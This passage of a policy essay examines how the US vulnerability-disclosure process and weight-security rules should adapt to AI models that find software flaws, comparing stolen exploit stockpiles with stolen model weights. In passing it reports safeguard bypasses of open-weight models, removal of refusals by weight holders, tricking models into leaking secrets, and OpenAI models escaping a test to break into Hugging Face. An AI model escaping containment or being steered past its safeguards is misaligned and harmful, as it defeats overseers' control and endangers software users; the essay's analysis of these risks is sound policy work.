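People who have run or studied the process began raising these questions publicly as soon as Mythos Preview appeared. In April 2026 Morgan Adamski warned of a coming "equity conversation" over whether to tell vendors about AI-found flaws or keep them for offensive use, according to the intelligence digest *IC Technology & Surveillance* (2026). Adamski became executive director of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, in June 2024 (U.S. Cyber Command, *Morgan M. Adamski Appointed as Next Executive Director of USCYBERCOM*, 2024), and had earlier led both defensive and offensive work at the NSA (speaker biography in SANS, *SEC536*). Two weeks before the warning, Adamski and two other security leaders had said that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, 2026). The debate is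 therefore partly about what happens to flaws after the government discloses them.

Melissa Hathaway, who led cybersecurity reviews for Presidents Bush and Obama, concentrates on that problem in an article whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. She blames decades of "technical debt", flaws that companies left in their products to ship them quickly. She argues that disclosure has been reactive and fragmented, and should become a coordinated national and international effort by governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency response teams. She calls for faster repair, large-scale coordination of patching and steady investment in tools that fix flaws automatically, before adversaries use the same models to attack. A reader of Schneier's blog objected that Hathaway gives the world 12 to 24 months to do this without explaining where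 the figure comes from.

Better repair would make the VEP's disclosures more valuable, since a flaw does less harm once hospitals have installed the fix, but the board would still have to decide which flaws to keep. There is also a dispute over whether governments should coordinate this work. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that government-run clearinghouses have failed to deliver timely information that companies can act on, and that a new one would centralise power and stifle innovation. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, points out that companies can choose among federal, state and private schemes for sharing AI-found flaws. That range of schemes looks like the fragmentation Hathaway complains of.

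The most direct challenge to the VEP came in September from Healey and Daniel, whose *After the Flood* calls in its title for moving beyond the process. They argue that the United States must change how it retains flaws for offensive operations because of the coming flood of AI-found vulnerabilities. They start from the government's history as one of the earliest and heaviest users of zero-days. Daniel's position is notable because in 2014 he publicly defended weighing each flaw on its merits.

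Healey had described the expected flood in more detail in July. He thinks the near future will resemble the years around 2003, when worms (programs that spread between machines by themselves) caused most of the serious damage on the internet. SQL Slammer reached essentially every vulnerable machine in less than ten minutes, and worms cost more than $250 billion in today's money between 1999 and 2004. They needed no trickery, because nearly all computers had the same flaws. Rob Joyce and Daniel, both former White House coordinators, expect something similar. Joyce compares it to a forest fire that clears away old software, and Daniel expects "our legacy technical debt" to come due.

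Healey does not discuss the VEP in that article, but the history bears on VEP decisions. A flaw that a worm could exploit in a widely used product can do far more harm than one that gives access to a single chosen target. Healey also accepts that long espionage operations against well-defended targets depend more on deception than on having many flaws to exploit. If that is right, intelligence agencies could give up many of the flaws that are most dangerous to everyone else and keep much of their ability to spy.

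### Possible repairs

Most published proposals for reforming the VEP were written before AI models began finding vulnerabilities in large numbers. Kenway and Garcia proposed seven steps to the Biden administration for more transparency and accountability, which would help outsiders judge the process but would not make it faster. The security company Rapid7 has called for updates to the VEP because of AI, but its more detailed suggestions concern the public records that companies use to decide which flaws to patch first. It wants those records to show whether an AI system has verifiably exploited a flaw, whether attackers could combine it with others, and how to tell whether they could reach the vulnerable code in practice.

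Several other fixes follow from the charter or from older arguments. Ideas marked "inference" in the table go beyond what the people named have proposed.

| Repair | Origin | Strain it would ease | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose whole classes of flaws automatically | Inference from the charter's exclusion for quick disclosures | Volume | Someone has to sort the flaws |
| Limit the number retained | Inference from Ablon and Bogart, who thought a few backups per product might be enough | Replacement, volume | Agencies would keep the most powerful flaws |
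| Set short expiry dates | Schwartz and Knake wanted quick replacement and earlier disclosure; dates tied to new models are an inference | Annual review | Aitel and Tait say an agency needs about two years to make full use of a flaw |
| Review search campaigns | Inference | Threshold, volume | The board would learn what the agencies are targeting |
| Automate the triage | Rapid7, for public records; its use in the VEP is an inference | Volume, speed | The model's ratings can be wrong |
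| Disclose when a deadline passes | Inference | Speed, volume | Agencies could contest every case to gain time |

Automatic disclosure would probably do the most good for the least trouble. The rule could cover any flaw that an agency has never used and cannot connect to a particular target. Aitel and Tait's best objection, that disclosure can expose past operations, doesn't apply to unused flaws. A vendor might still learn something about how good the NSA's model is, but it could learn much the same by running a commercial model.

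A numerical limit would make agencies choose which flaws to keep, and they know the flaws they hold better than the board does. But they might meet the limit by disclosing only minor bugs. A limit per product would work well for spare flaws in the same product, but the board would still have to debate the most dangerous flaws individually.

An expiry rule would require the agency to persuade the board to keep a flaw secret past a set date, whereas a retained flaw now stays secret until the board decides otherwise. Expiry could instead depend on a test. Whenever a capable open-weight model came out, the agency would run it several times on every product in which it held a flaw, and disclose any of those flaws that the model found. The agency could still keep flaws that models cannot find for the two years that Aitel and Tait thought an agency needed. Relying on the test alone would be unwise,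 because a rival may have a better model that it has not released.

In a campaign review, the agency would go to the board before it searched for flaws. It would name the product, explain why it wanted access, and say what it would do with any flaws beyond the one or two it needed. A single decision could cover hundreds of findings, including unchecked crashes, which the charter does not now cover. This is the only repair in the table that would apply to an agency's ability to find flaws before it had found any. The agencies would also resist it more than the others, because a list of planned searches would show ten departments which foreign systems the NSA hoped to enter. They would probably try to exempt their most important campaigns by claiming the exception for sensitive operations. The board could start by reviewing searches of software that is common in the United States, where the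 public has most at stake.

Most of the other repairs would depend on automated triage, since someone must classify each of 4,000 flaws. Models are not yet good enough to do this unchecked. Outside firms often disagreed with Claude when it rated a flaw critical, and an equities board would care most about those flaws. It also matters who runs the model. Axios reported that CISA at first had no access to Mythos Preview. If only the NSA can estimate how easily a rival would find a flaw, Homeland Security has to trust an estimate from the agency that wants to keep the flaw.

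Together, some of these repairs could bring the board's workload back to a manageable size. As an invented example, suppose automatic disclosure removed 3,800 of the 4,000 yearly submissions, and the board kept no more than 40 flaws at a time and reviewed each of them every four months. Each monthly meeting would then cover about 17 new flaws and ten reviews, few enough that the board could still argue about each one. The agencies would fight over how to define the classes, however.

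## A stolen exploit stockpile compared with stolen model weights

In the hypothetical ministry case, the yearly chance of a leak (q) was 1 percent and the harm from a leak (L) was $200 million. Three real losses from US stockpiles suggest both numbers can be much higher.

### EternalBlue

On August 13, 2016, the Shadow Brokers posted a set of NSA hacking tools online and offered to auction more. The first set attacked firewalls, and Cisco soon confirmed that it had not known about one of the flaws in its products. In January 2017, the group advertised a collection of Windows tools.

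The most dangerous of these was EternalBlue, which used a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It could take over a machine across a network without the user clicking on anything. The Washington Post later reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017, seven months after the Shadow Brokers first appeared. The group published EternalBlue on April 14, so users had a month to install the patch before the exploit became public.

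Many organisations had not installed the patch. On May 12 a worm called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, encrypting their files and demanding a ransom. It disrupted about a third of England's health service trusts and forced them to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. A common estimate of the worldwide damage is $4 billion, but others are far lower. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.

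NotPetya followed on June 27, 105 days after the patch was released. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread from there through the networks of multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk, destroying data. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. The stolen exploits do not account for all of that damage, because NotPetya also collected passwords from the machines it infected and used them to reach computers that had the patch.

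EternalBlue kept working on unpatched computers. In August 2018, nearly 17 months after the patch was released, a variant of WannaCry halted production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

If L is $10 billion, even a 1 percent yearly chance of a leak has an expected cost of $100 million a year, ten times what reading the ministry's files was worth in the invented case. But EternalBlue was extreme, since very few exploits can let a worm spread through so much of the world's software.

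### Losses at the CIA and at Trenchant

On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing internal CIA files under the name Vault 7. The files described tools for breaking into phones, web browsers and smart TVs, and a CIA audit found that the leak had compromised 91 of the agency's more than 500 hacking tools. WikiLeaks said it would withhold the tools' code, which made the files less useful to criminals than the Shadow Brokers' release. A court later sentenced Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, to 40 years in prison, mostly for the leak. The CIA's internal review concluded that if the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks, the agency might still not have known they were gone.

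In the most recent case, an insider sold stolen exploits to a buyer with good reason to keep the sale quiet. Peter Williams was general manager of a US defence contractor that makes exploits for the US government and selected allies. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* identifies the contractor as Trenchant and the buyer as Operation Zero, a Russian broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. The broker openly advertises that it resells exploits to the Russian government. Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025, and a federal judge in Washington sentenced him in February 2026.

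Williams admitted the thefts cost the contractor $35 million, so the sale price is a poor guide to the loss. A prosecutor said the tools would have let Russia get into millions of devices, but the Department of Justice did not connect them to any particular attack. The contracts also provided for regular payments for support after the sale, so even a professional broker expected the exploits to need upkeep, presumably because software updates can break an exploit without fixing the flaw it uses.

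Once the NSA knew of its loss, it could tell Microsoft exactly what to fix. Trenchant could in principle do the same for eight components, though its government customers would then be unable to use them either. Stolen exploits lose value after a warning as vendors write patches and users install them, but installation took well over a year at TSMC. The holder can give a warning only after it discovers the theft, and Williams was stealing for three years.

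These cases also give a very rough estimate of q. If ten US agencies and contractors held large collections over the past ten years, three known losses would mean about a 3 percent chance of loss per collection per year. Some thefts have probably gone undiscovered, a concern raised in the CIA's review, so the true figure is probably higher. The chance of losing any one exploit is lower, because a thief rarely gets the whole collection.

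### The same theft with a model

Nobody has publicly reported the theft of a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, so the consequences must be inferred from related evidence. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies such a model's weights and the developer notices a month later.

The developer can't recall the stolen copy or send vendors a list of flaws, and the thief can keep searching new software. But the developer can run its own copy on the software the thief is most likely to attack. Separate runs of the same model find many of the same flaws, so the developer could find many, but not all, of the flaws the thief would find and report them first. This is the closest equivalent to the NSA's warning to Microsoft. It costs much more, because the developer has to search a large part of the world's software to protect against a thief who may want to attack only a few programs.

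A thief who steals a model's weights also needs computing power and a harness, the software that lets the model run code, read files and remember earlier work. Aspen Digital describes how the security researcher Niels Provos used a harness to reproduce some of Mythos Preview's findings with weaker commercial models. Harnesses are fairly easy to get, and Cisco has published an open specification for building them. Computing power may be a bigger obstacle. US intelligence agencies reportedly lacked enough new chips to run some American models, and a thief subject to export controls could have the same problem.

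An experiment with an open-weight model gives the best idea of how much work it takes to produce exploits with stolen weights, since anyone who downloads such a model is in much the same position as a thief. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, attack Firefox as an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources might. They gave it only information that was public when each version came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet shipped to users. The model built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, with up to 48 hours for each.

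Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and failed attempts. A state or a successful criminal group could easily afford that. However, spending that much does not guarantee a working attack. The team spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, and none worked.

The Firefox attacks also show that patches can hinder someone who has a model. The attacks on the most recent versions all relied on a second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's protections. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the October 27 release. They expect the fix to make later attacks of this kind harder. Someone with the model can use it to look for a replacement flaw, but may not find one quickly.

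A stolen copy also stays the same unless the thief trains it further. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that within eight months of Mythos Preview's announcement in April, two newer models could reliably break into the much harder Zero Energy network. A defender with one of those models would have an advantage over a thief still using Mythos Preview. Further training needs skilled people and much more computing power than running the model, although someone with the weights can often easily stop a model from refusing harmful requests.

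### One hundred exploits against ten a month

Suppose a thief steals 100 working exploits, and each year vendors patch half of those that still work. After one year 50 are left, and after two years 25.

Another thief steals a model that produces ten exploits a month. At first, nobody has fixed the flaws these exploits use. But defenders are running an equally good model, so the share of the thief's new exploits that rely on already fixed flaws rises steadily, reaching 100 percent after T months. Vendors patch the flaws used by the working exploits at the same rate as those used by the stolen exploits, half of them each year.

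Over those T months, half of the thief's finds work on average. The total number of working exploits is therefore

10 × T ÷ 2 = 5T

which equals 100 when T is 20 months.

| What the thief took | Working exploits gained in all | Still working after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 exploits | 100 | 50 | 25 | 13 |
| Model, defenders catch up in 6 months | 30 | 17 | 8 | 4 |
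| Model, 12 months | 60 | 38 | 19 | 10 |
| Model, 20 months | 100 | 58 | 38 | 19 |
| Model, 36 months | 180 | 70 | 77 | 51 |
| Model, defenders never catch up | No limit | 87 | 130 | 151 |

The yearly patching rate doesn't affect which theft is worse, because it is the same for both thieves. If vendors patch half of the working exploits each year, an exploit lasts about 1.44 years on average, whether the thief stole it or found it later with the stolen model. Each thief's total use is therefore 1.44 years multiplied by the number of working exploits gained.

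The comparison depends on how many exploits the stolen model finds each month and how long defenders take to catch up. If the thief has twice as many computers and finds 20 exploits a month instead of 10, the model matches the stockpile when defenders take ten months to catch up instead of 20.

That time probably varies a great deal between products. Stenberg's team had already searched curl with other AI tools and had nearly caught up before Mythos Preview arrived. For a medical device whose maker has gone out of business, defenders will never catch up. Most software is somewhere in between. Few of the flaws Anthropic has reported are known to have been patched, which suggests that catching up often takes longer than a few months. A thief can also choose products whose makers are slow to fix flaws.

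Warning vendors reduces the harm from a stolen stockpile. Suppose the agency discovers the theft immediately and warns every vendor, so that half of the remaining exploits stop working every three months instead of every year. The thief then gets a quarter as much use out of them. In that case, a stolen model would do more harm than the stolen stockpile if defenders took more than five months to catch up.

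The example favours the model because a real thief would find fewer exploits each month as the easier flaws ran out. It also counts every exploit equally, although a stockpile probably contains exploits that an agency has picked and tested for its most important targets. One exploit like EternalBlue could do more damage than everything the thief with the model finds.

### How far behind open-weight models are

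A thief's advantage also shrinks when a similar model becomes free to download. In July 2026 the best open-weight models were well behind the best US models on the hardest task, achieving full control. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes, compared the open-weight Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench's 41 known flaws in Chrome. The best US models achieved full control on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

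Kimi K3 did better on the British institute's simulated attack on a small company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best US models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks, averaged 11. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

Around the same time, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that open-weight models might not repeat the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

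GLM-5.3 arrived in August and went a long way towards doing so. Anthropic's researchers concluded that it was close enough to Mythos Preview to end their model's head start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, but other tests also place GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models.

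Those tests, however, show a larger gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 scores about where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, a record for an open-weight model but still behind the leading models. GLM-5.3 may therefore be nearly as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits but weaker at the rest of an attack.

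The lag of about six and a half months before anyone can download a comparable model limits how much difference a theft can make. In the worked example, the thief finds at most 65 exploits in that time if defenders fix nothing, and about 54 if defenders are on course to catch up in 20 months. The model would have to find more than 15 a month to match the stockpile of 100 within the lag. Once the lag ends, the thief still has the stolen model but could download one as good.

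The lag could also be the wrong measure for the most serious theft. It compares released models, but a spy inside an AI company might copy an unreleased one. The thief's lead would then be longer by however many months the company kept the model to itself.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. Lambert reasoned that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public sign of new harm, and that an April leak would have brought more attacks sooner without changing the kind of danger people faced. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, by contrast, had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model.

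By the end of the month, after PHP2Shell and other critical flaws had come out, Lambert still largely held this view but was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). Lambert pointed out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for example, an attacker has to set up a web page and get victims to visit it.

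GLM-5.3's release is good evidence of what a widely shared model does in the short run, but poor evidence of what a leak in April would have done. By September, defenders in Project Glasswing had spent five months searching for vulnerabilities, and Fasano and colleagues put the number found in critical software at more than 10,000. An April leak would have given attackers the same model before nearly all of that work. A month is also too short to reveal espionage, which victims may take years to notice.

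Developers' choices and government rules can lengthen the lag. China has proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, removed cyber-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it does not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports. But Ament and colleagues noted that, on early benchmark results, Kimi K3.1 Pro might still be better than GLM-5.3 at attacks like theirs, perhaps because finding flaws depends heavily on general coding skill.

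### A stolen backlog

A thief who broke into an AI company could also copy its list of unfixed software flaws. This would be much more like stealing a stockpile than stealing weights, because the company would know which flaws the thief had.

Such lists are already long. According to Aspen Digital, in May 2026 Anthropic had confirmed 1,587 serious flaws in open-source projects and reported about 530 of them, so the maintainers did not know about more than 1,000. By November it had up to 4,147 confirmed flaws of all severities that it had not reported.

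These entries are descriptions of flaws, whereas the Shadow Brokers had finished exploits. How much this difference protects the public depends on which models a thief can get. With Kimi K3 in July, a thief would probably have needed skilled people to turn the hardest entries into exploits. GLM-5.3 could do much more of that work. If the thief turned one in 40 of those 4,147 flaws into exploits, they would have about 100, as many as the stockpile in the worked example.

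Outside experts have already confirmed part of the company's backlog, so a thief who stole it would also avoid the work of checking those flaws. A thief with stolen weights would have to search for flaws and sort the real ones from the false alarms, and might need months to find as many. The stolen backlog would be most useful in the first weeks, before vendors could react.

Anthropic could warn every maintainer on the day it discovered the theft, but its warnings would be less effective than the NSA's warning to Microsoft. Microsoft had a large paid staff and one main problem to fix. Anthropic's findings come from more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and several maintainers had already asked it in May to send reports more slowly. Anthropic would have to decide which maintainers to help first, and could offer them draft patches written by its models. Publishing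 the whole list would let users switch off vulnerable features, but would also give the list to every other attacker.

Unlike a model, a backlog becomes less dangerous as its owner works through it, since each fix leaves a thief one flaw fewer.

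## Proposals for governing models that can produce exploits

Whether stockpile rules would work for model weights depends on how the two compare, feature by feature.

| Feature | Government exploit stockpile | Frontier model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A government agency | Usually a private company, or anyone at all if the weights are open |
| Contents | Particular flaws and exploits for particular products | Numbers that let a computer find flaws, write software and do much else |
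| Lawful civilian uses | Hardly any beyond testing | Most of what customers do with the model |
| Effect of disclosure | The vendor can patch the flaw | Everyone gets the model, and no vendor can patch it |
| Decay | An exploit stops working as users install the patch | The model finds less as defenders catch up, but its holder can search new code |
| Cost of copying | Almost nothing | Little more than storage, though running the copy takes many chips |
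| Who bears the harm | Users of the affected products | Users of any software that someone chooses to search |

Of the rules for exploit stockpiles, those on custody are the easiest to apply to models, because they suit anything dangerous and easy to copy. An agency can keep its exploits on a few closed networks and limit which staff can reach them, and a developer can do the same with its model's weights. Access logs also carry over, and for a model they should cover people who handle the weights or use a version without safeguards. Logging every customer's requests for this purpose would mostly record people who have nothing to do with security.

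The VEP's review process needs more adapting to cover how models are used. Its Equities Review Board considers flaws one at a time, but a model's weights contain no list of flaws, so reviewers would have to ask what software someone plans to search and what they will do with the results. Legislators could receive a yearly report like the VEP's, with the number of organisations that hold a copy of the model, any thefts of it, and the number of flaws found and patched.

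The VEP's default of disclosure doesn't carry over to the models themselves, because publishing a model's weights would help attackers without fixing any vulnerabilities. A developer can disclose only the vulnerabilities the model finds, and that requires a separate rule.

### Guarding the weights

Custody rules would require developers to keep few copies of their model weights, restrict and record access to them, and report any theft. RAND argued for strict protection in 2024, warning that adequate security might require much more investment than companies were on track to make.

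AI companies already accept that model weights should be secured. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies and lists weight security among the elements they share. But the commitments are voluntary, and a company could weaken its own when a competitor pulls ahead.

Two bills in Congress would at least make it harder for developers to hide thefts of model weights. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced in the House by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about a theft or a serious attempt. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would allow 72 hours, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a Canary Institute analysis. A prompt report would help most if the developer then ran its own copy of the model on the software the thief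 was likely to attack.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues for starting with the models companies use internally. This makes sense because a thief who copied an unreleased model would have the longest lead over everyone else.

The main objection to custody rules is that a rival can copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights, through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* describes industrial-scale Chinese campaigns to distill the models that are best at finding flaws. But a rival has to query a model to distill it, so a model that nobody outside the company can use is at little risk of distillation, though its weights could still be stolen.

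### Who gets the model first

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected that a private company was deciding which infrastructure to defend first, and that if it missed a flaw in a hospital's software, the people harmed would have had no say. They also thought that the roughly fifty organisations chosen could not replace the wider research community. Models do best on code that resembles their training data, so they may need specialists' help with medical devices and industrial controls. An attacker with that specialist knowledge could successfully target those systems.

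In a 2026 paper for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, four security and policy staff at the American cable company Comcast propose shared rules for early access to models that can produce exploits. Their proposal, Responsible Advanced Access, is modeled on coordinated disclosure. Researchers and vendors fought over how to handle flaws until bodies such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University helped turn good practice into common standards. The proposed rules would specify who qualifies for access, what they must do in return, which groups get it first, who coordinates the process, and what happens to anyone who misuses the model.

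Under the Aspen Digital paper's criteria, organisations would qualify if their failure could endanger national security, the economy or public safety, or if their technology made them well placed to find important flaws. They would have to handle the model securely and share what they learned. The paper leaves coordination to existing public-private bodies and describes licensing as unnecessary. The document company might qualify because hospitals depend on its program, even though it is far too small to have been an obvious choice for Project Glasswing. Comcast would probably qualify too, so its staff have an interest in the outcome.

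Published rules could also protect developers from political pressure. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that without a common standard each company has to negotiate with Washington alone. It contrasts the classified threshold in the June order with the EU's AI Act, which states publicly when officials may examine a model. *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access*, written in the summer, condemns the administration's opaque and politicised case-by-case decisions about who may use new models.

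The comparison with coordinated disclosure has limits, though. A researcher and a vendor usually both want the flaw fixed, whereas companies would compete for early access. According to *Policy Pulse*, the publication ProMarket has asked whether selective access to Mythos Preview might already break US antitrust law. Each new member also adds people who could misuse the model. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos in April despite the short list of members, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*.

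A board could also be slow. If it took two months to choose the first users, about as long as the VEP can take to decide on a disputed flaw, it would use up 29 to 50 percent of a four-to-seven-month lead over open-weight models.

### Telling the government what a model can do

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed that anyone who discovered a dangerous ability in a model, including its developer, a hired tester or an independent researcher, should report it to a coordinator, ideally inside the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and send the serious ones to agencies and companies that could respond. The aim was to give defenders as much time as possible before attackers learned of the ability or got a model that had it.

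One of their hypothetical scenarios resembles what happened two years later. Partway through training, a company notices that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA checks the finding and alerts the NSC. The company tightens its security, and agencies use the model to find flaws so they can be patched. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect.

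Events in 2026 were less orderly than in the scenario. The NSA and CAISI had Mythos Preview before CISA did, open-weight models came close to matching it within months, and most of the flaws Anthropic reported still had no known patch in November. The scenario may have been too optimistic about how quickly people could repair software after a warning.

Congress has not created the coordinator. President Trump rescinded the 2023 order whose reporting requirements O'Brien and colleagues wanted to strengthen, and the June 2026 order made sharing voluntary. Gold Eagle, the new federal clearinghouse, collects reports about flaws, not model capabilities. Companies considering joining it also face unsettled questions of liability and confidentiality, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

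Moran's bill is closest to the 2024 proposal. A developer would have seven days to report that its model could seriously help attackers, for example by finding flaws in important software on a large scale. Commerce would tell congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or ongoing, and otherwise within 30 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day for a continuing violation.

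The FRONTIER Act's deadline is shorter, but the reporting triggers that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes are mostly incidents, such as unauthorised access to weights or a developer losing control of a model. A developer might not have to report that a model had turned out to be very good at finding flaws. State laws may also leave gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI concluded that OpenAI might have had no legal duty to disclose the incident.

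A company might also fear that its report would help the government's own hackers. Moran's bill allows Commerce to share reports with intelligence agencies, and the reports must include any relevant system vulnerability the developer knows about. The bill limits how a report can be used against the developer, but it doesn't forbid agencies from exploiting the flaws it describes. The VEP would probably apply if the vendor didn't yet know about the flaw. To avoid this, a company could tell vendors about the flaws first, or describe what its model can do without listing them.

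### Time to fix flaws before release

Project Glasswing gave selected companies time to fix their software before models like Mythos became widely available. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington research centre CSIS with funding from Google's charitable arm, proposes a mandatory 30-day government review before the release of any new model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Reviewers would test for 10 to 15 dangerous abilities, including the ability to carry out a complete attack on a high-value target.

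CSIS also recommends that the government keep none of the flaws found during this review for intelligence use. It reasons that a rival could find the same flaws within a few months, so the United States should use its lead to fix them. This argument works well for flaws that any capable model can find, but less well for a rare flaw in a well-defended phone. Still, under a complete ban, developers would not have to worry about reviewers collecting exploits.

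Companies that signed the EU's code of practice, such as Anthropic, must already complete a full process of assessing and reducing systemic risks, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, from the law firm CMS. Just Security criticizes the EU's rules for not specifying how much risk a company must remove. It calls for regulators to have the power to test a model and stop its release if the danger is too great.

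The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage, but it is unclear how much would count as property damage. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

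Thirty days would be too short for most repairs. In September and October 2026, known patches for the flaws Anthropic found in open-source software rose by about 100 a month. At that rate, fixing 4,000 flaws would take more than three years. Companies with large security teams are much faster. Mozilla reported fixing 271 Firefox flaws after it got Mythos Preview (Uren, 2026, *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*).

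One commenter on *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access* thought that even a few months of fixing had been nowhere near enough, because the world's software was in such bad shape. But if a release had to wait for the slowest maintainer, nobody else could use the model, and open-weight models would keep improving in the meantime. It might be better to wait only until vendors have fixed the worst flaws in the most widely used programs. Many of those programs depend on volunteers, and CSIS recommends publicly funding open-source repairs.

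### A duty to report what the model finds

The commenter who thought a few months of fixing had not been enough also proposed that the models should make sure vendors hear about flaws. If a model found a flaw in software with a public security contact, it would email the vendor. It could instead ask the user to prove that they had reported the flaw or worked for the vendor. The commenter argued that defenders and criminals ask a model for the same thing but differ in whom they tell afterwards.

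This duty would also apply to government use. If the NSA searched the document program with a model on the developer's servers, the document company would be notified. The agency would surely demand an exemption. Congress could make each exemption depend on an ERB decision to retain the flaw, so that the board would at least learn of the flaw.

The emails might overwhelm maintainers. A single researcher can start a separate search for every file in a program, and each false alarm could produce another email. One contributor to the mailing-list debate that included Lang wrote that many projects already discard AI-generated reports, and doubted that a model could catch its own mistakes by rechecking its report. Attackers could also trick a model into sending a malicious file under a trusted company's name, or into emailing a customer's secrets to a stranger. Companies could filter the reports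 and remove duplicates, but someone with a copy of the model's weights could switch the emails off.

A narrower law could cover only the flaws that AI companies find with their own models. The deadline could start when someone confirms a flaw, whereas Anthropic's deadlines start only when it sends a report. But under a strict deadline, companies might send reports faster than volunteers could read them.

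Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. *Policy Pulse* lists deadlines of 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification and 14 days for a final report. The requirement does not cover an AI company that finds a flaw in another company's product.

### Waiting for better data

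In May 2026, Uren argued that the government should watch and learn before imposing strict rules. Provos had reproduced some of Mythos's findings with older models, so Uren thought that holding back the newest models for 90 days might achieve less than people hoped. The questions to answer first included how many zero-days each new model uncovers, how severe they are, whether the number is rising and whether vendors patch them. Uren also wanted to know what older and open-weight models can do, and whether the leading AI companies are acting responsibly.

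Seven months later, some of the answers are available. Disclosures have risen sharply, most of the flaws that Anthropic reported have no known patch, and open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones. But nobody has published the total number of zero-days that each model has found, and OpenAI doesn't have to publish any counts. A government that simply waits learns only what companies choose to reveal. In an essay for Schneier on Security, Schneier and Lie proposed making companies publish overall performance figures, which would make waiting more useful.

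The case for waiting is also weaker when a mistake would be permanent. Congress can repeal a reporting rule that proves useless, but nobody can take back a model's weights once a company publishes them or a thief copies them. It would therefore be reasonable to wait for more data before licensing models, but not before protecting their weights.

### Objections to the stockpile comparison

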